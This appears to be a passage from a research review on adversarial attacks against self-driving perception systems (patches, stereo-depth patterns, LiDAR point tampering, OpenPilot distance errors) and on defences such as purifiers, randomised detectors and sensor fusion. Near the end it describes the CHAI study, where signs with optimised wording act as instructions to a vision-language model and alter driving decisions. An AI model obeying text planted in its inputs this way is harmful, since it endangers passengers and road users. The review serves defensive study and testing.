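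Automatic differentiation can compute gradients through DU-AP's five small layers as it does through the segmentation network, and DU-AP does not have the hidden gradients of equilibrium models. Its designers could therefore run an adaptive test with only a small change to their existing PGD code.

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test. Backpropagating through their denoising steps, often hundreds of them, takes a lot of memory, and the random noise they add gives a different gradient on every run. Testers have two workarounds:

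- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forwards but uses a simpler function to compute the gradient. The simplest choice is to pretend that the purifier returns its input unchanged, which is roughly true of a good purifier.
- Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the purifier several times with different random noise and averages the gradients.

An attack that uses these workarounds is adaptive, but its gradient is inexact, so the model's accuracy under the attack may overstate how robust the defence is.

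Savva and colleagues used both workarounds to test GuardAI's diffusion purifier, which takes larger denoising steps than a standard one and is over 85% smaller. Accuracy under attack was 55.7% with the standard purifier and 74.3% with GuardAI's. They credit the gain to efficiency but don't explain why a smaller model that takes fewer steps should be more robust. It's also possible that the approximate gradient worked less well against one purifier than the other. A tester could check this with an exact gradient, which is more practical to compute when there are fewer steps. Savva and colleagues don't name the dataset or the attack size, so the 74.3% is hard to compare with other results.

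### Patches, purifiers and randomised detectors

Much of the physical research concerns patches, printed patterns that an attacker attaches to an object so that a detector misses it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdROD* that purification and adversarial training both depend too heavily on the attacks their designers had in mind. They tested several purifiers on photographs with digitally inserted patches. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes sharply, SAC looks for patches and removes them, and Jedi looks for regions with unusually high information content. The table shows how often the detector missed, misclassified or badly misplaced the object.

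| Object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, standard patch | 72.8% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 65.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign, smooth patch | 37.5% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 48.3% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 33.2% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

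SAC works well on the square patches it was built for but makes no difference on stop signs. LGS and Jedi do worse than no defence against the smooth patch. Wu and colleagues computed these patches against the undefended detector, so the purifiers failed even though the patches were not designed to evade them.

The study did not include an unrolled purifier. DU-AP and LightPure don't search for patches, so they would not fail in quite the same way, but they are designed for attacks that make small changes, and a patch makes large ones. LightPure's wavelet step is meant to preserve strong edges, so with a threshold of 0.015 it would reduce a fine-detail value of 0.3 in a patch only to 0.285.

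Adversarial training is easier to test because the retrained network is the whole defence, so an ordinary white-box attack on it is already adaptive. Its weakness in the table is generalisation. The detector trained on stop-sign patches did very well on stop signs but slightly worse than the undefended detector on people with square patches.

AdROD takes a different route and keeps changing the detector. A small network turns random numbers into two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to the weights of an existing detector:

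$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Ten new detectors with varied weights process each frame, and each receives a copy of the image with the pixels shuffled differently inside small blocks. An attacker may know the whole design but not the random numbers drawn for the current frame. Varying the weights alone reduced attack success on stop signs to 61.3%, shuffling alone reduced it to 49.8%, and the two together reduced it to 19.5%.

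In the adaptive test, the attacker could generate sample detectors and optimise a patch against them. The attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, which is a good result for the defence. An attacker who sampled ten detectors instead of two should have known more about the defence, yet success fell to 15.3%. Those patches also fooled the undefended detector in only 22.2% of images, compared with 62.1% for the patches made with two samples. Wu and colleagues explain that one patch has to fool many detectors at once, which is the purpose of randomising. But the optimisation evidently worked poorly, and an attacker who spent longer on it might do better, so 25.7% is only the highest rate they found.

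### Real signs and real lenses

Wu and colleagues also printed a patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and approached it with a vehicle-mounted camera. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector from 20 to 12 m away. It worked in every frame between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% of frames at closer range. With AdROD running continuously, the patch's average success rate was 2.5%.

In recordings from a third-party security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller and the vehicle moved at 20 km/h, AdROD cut the success rates of two patches from 72% and 76% of frames to 22% and 31%. Even with this defence, attacks succeeded about ten times as often as on the designers' own road. This is a reason to want an outside test of DU-AP, whose results also come from its designers.

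Attacks that work in software don't reliably work in the physical world either. *DepthVanish* reports that repeated textures that misled stereo depth estimation in software performed poorly as physical patches until their layout was changed. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that in low light, attacks that tune individual pixels had almost no effect, while a patch built from larger structures gave an error above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on every pixel, such as those on DU-AP and LightPure, are a severe test in one respect because the attacker controls so many values, but they don't show how a purifier would handle the coarser patterns that remain effective in the real world.

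An attacker can also alter the sensor. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies damage to a camera's cover that shifts the estimated depth of objects. On a commercial stereo camera, damage on only one side corrupted the combined depth estimate. None of the image-enhancement methods in the study fully removed the effect. One also suppressed real light sources, including a vehicle's headlights, which made the vehicle harder to see and changed its estimated depth. A purifier in front of a depth network could also suppress real light sources.

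### When the classical algorithm is fooled too

A stereo camera estimates distance from the disparity $d$, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images:

$$Z = \frac{Fb}{d}$$

Here $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the two cameras. Classical algorithms find $d$ by searching for the shift at which the two images match best.

Repeated patterns make this search ambiguous. With $F = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.3$ m, a fence 15 m away has a correct disparity of 20 pixels. If the fence's bars repeat every 5 pixels, the images match just as well at 15 and 25 pixels, which correspond to distances of 20 m and 12 m. The objective then has several equally good minima, and running the solver for longer won't identify the right one.

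The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers there and at two universities in Japan found this weakness in both classical matching algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other ordinary objects can cause the same error without any attacker.

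Sofer and colleagues showed that an attacker can move the minimum of an objective, and here the scene itself can create false minima. The geometry in the formula is correct, so a badly chosen sensor model is not the cause. An unrolled network derived from the matching objective would have the same ambiguity unless its learned part could resolve it from the rest of the scene.

The repair, however, supports the case for understanding the algorithm. Rampazzi's team traced the errors to their cause and changed the classical software so that it recognises repetition and avoids choosing a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples, and tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle. The university's account gives no error rates and mentions no adaptive attack on the repaired systems, so it is hard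 to tell how much protection the repairs offer. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage covering a whole vehicle that fooled stereo models, and a check for repetition would not necessarily catch it.

### LiDAR detectors when points appear, move or vanish

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four object detectors, using the driving datasets nuScenes and Waymo. The attacks tampered with recorded point clouds in several ways, but none were physical. The table gives the relative loss in average precision (AP), a score that reflects both missed and false detections, for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on nuScenes. The second column gives the score over all classes without an attack.

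| Detector | Mean AP, no attack | Points added | Points moved | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 36.5% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 66.9 | 54.8% | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 21.9% | 85.8% | 31.7% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 70.5 | 31.8% | 81.5% | 34.8% |

PointPillars and PillarNeSt group points into vertical columns, and added points hurt them most. The other two detectors divide space into small boxes, and their scores nearly collapse when points move. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, despite better accuracy on ordinary data. PillarNeSt loses a larger share of its score than PointPillars in all three table columns, though it starts from a much higher score.

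A fifth attack, which had no access to the detector's internals, reduced detection performance by at most about 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust to black-box attacks in general, but one attack method is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

The study did not test purifiers, but it shows that such a test should include attacks that add, move and remove points, because the type of attack strongly affected how much a detector's performance dropped. The published attacks on DU-AP change the distance values in a range image, which resembles moving points along their beams. DU-AP's results may therefore not carry over to attacks that add or remove points.

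### Distance errors in a production driving system

OpenPilot is Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, which people use on public roads under a driver's supervision. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead by altering that car's part of the image in recorded driving videos. The strongest attack, a refined version of PGD, caused an average error of 34.45 m when the car was within 20 m, so a car 15 m ahead could seem to be almost 50 m away. Random noise caused an error of 0.30 m.

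The next table shows the average error under the PGD attack with different defences. A positive error means the car appears farther away than it is, and a negative error means it appears closer.

| Defence | Error within 20 m (m) | Error at 60–80 m (m) | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | about 20 ms |
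| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | none |
| DiffPIR | 4.98 | −3.77 | 1–2 s |

DiffPIR is particularly relevant because it is a plug-and-play method and therefore model-based. It alternates between a pretrained diffusion model, which proposes a clean image, and a data-consistency step like the one in the LiDAR networks. DiffPIR had the lowest error at close range, where errors are most dangerous. However, it takes about 1 to 2 s to clean one image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m, and Chen and colleagues call this delay unacceptable. LightPure alternates in a similar way and takes 59 ms, so methods with this structure need not be slow.

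Chen and colleagues report no attack computed through DiffPIR, so its performance against an adaptive attacker is unknown. The averages can also understate the size of the errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Adversarial training has good results in the table, but the retrained network had an average error of −43 m at long range on images with only random noise added.

Their tests with stop signs are less informative. Random noise reduced the detector's average precision to 70.5%, while the PGD attack left it at 95.1%. An optimised attack of comparable size should do at least as much damage as noise, so the attack probably did not work properly. DiffPIR's precision of over 99% on those images is therefore weak evidence.

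### What the vehicle does

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured driving, which none of the OpenPilot tests did. The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for complete driving programs. The researchers attacked three of these programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, by placing patches in the simulated streets to make the car stop or leave its lane. The attacker knew the weights of the camera network but not the rest of the program.

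The stopping attack worked on all three. The steering attack misled the networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both systems use a conventional controller to turn the network's planned path into steering commands. If the path points too far from the next GPS waypoint, a rule makes the car steer towards the waypoint instead. The cars still stayed in their lanes when Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn. The patch caused a lane violation by TCP only after the researchers switched off TCP's rules.

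The GPS rule is far simpler than an unrolled network. It works because it uses information that a patch on the road cannot change, whereas a purifier has only the tampered image or scan. However, the rule offered no protection against an unnecessary stop, and the attackers did not try to keep the false path within its tolerance or to interfere with GPS. The experiment covered only two places in one simulated town.

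Wu and colleagues ran a system test of AdROD in the same simulator, with a patched stop sign. Without AdROD, the car missed the sign more often as its speed rose. With AdROD running continuously, it never missed the sign at speeds up to 40 km/h. However, the continuous version processes only 5.4 frames per second on an embedded computer, or one every 2 m at 40 km/h. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It averages 13.9 frames per second during an attack and 68.7 otherwise, but it occasionally missed the sign at 40 km/h.

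### Sensor fusion and vision-language models

Combining sensors can give a vehicle information that an attacker has not altered. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, describes a majority vote on braking between camera, radar and LiDAR. If an attacker fools only the camera, the other two sensors can outvote it. This depends on the sensors failing independently, and the damaged stereo camera shows that a second sensor doesn't help if the software merges both readings into one wrong answer.

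Fusion can also improve accuracy without making a system much less sensitive to noise. In one of GuardAI's tests, adding an infrared camera raised a drone detector's score from 39.9% to 53.3% on clean images and from 16.2% to 20.9% on images with random noise. Noise reduced the score by about 60% both with and without the infrared camera.

Fusion adds a weakness because it relies on the sensors being synchronized. If an attacker on the vehicle's network delays the camera by 100 ms, a car travelling at 50 km/h combines a LiDAR scan with an image from 1.4 m further back. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents a consistency check that compares the two streams over time. It detected delays to either sensor with an AUC of about 0.95, and most attacks on both at once with an AUC of 0.92. These scores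 are good, but they measure detection of delays, not of altered images.

In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained six vision-language models, which process images and text together, to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles. They then tested them against shadows on signs, patches on the road and camouflage on cars. Conventional networks lost 33 to 73 percentage points of accuracy under these attacks. The summary puts the average loss for vision-language models below 8%, but the detailed results average 8.7 points for models trained on one task each, and 12.7 for traffic signs. That is still a large advantage, but earlier researchers had designed these attacks to fool conventional networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues report none computed against the vision-language models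 themselves. The results show that the existing attacks transfer poorly, but an adaptive attack might do much better.

Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to read text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs in a scene with wording that a vision-language model might treat as an instruction. They optimised the signs' wording and appearance using only the model's responses. The signs changed the driving decision in 81.8% of simulated tests and in at least 87% of tests with a small robotic vehicle. A purifier does not protect against this attack, because a good one would keep the sign legible. According to Ismail's unnamed source at a self-driving company, no production car yet relies on such a model alone, and Mobileye's representative says something similar about the company's own system.

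### Model-based defences under the harder tests

None of these studies tested an unrolled purifier against an adaptive or physical attack, and none describes one in a production vehicle. The closest software test applied DiffPIR, a model-based defence, to the network of a driving system that people use, but it used only recorded video and no adaptive attack. The closest physical test was the University of Florida team's trial of its repaired matching algorithm on a real vehicle, but that algorithm is not an unrolled network.

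The GuardAI project may provide the first direct evidence. Savva and colleagues plan to test its defences on a Polaris Ranger, a small electric vehicle fitted with several sensors, and in a simulator that can model attacks on those sensors. They intend to measure how quickly the system detects an attack and how often it misses one or raises a false alarm. These measurements cover only detection, so to test the purifiers, they would also need to record how the vehicle drives with and without them.
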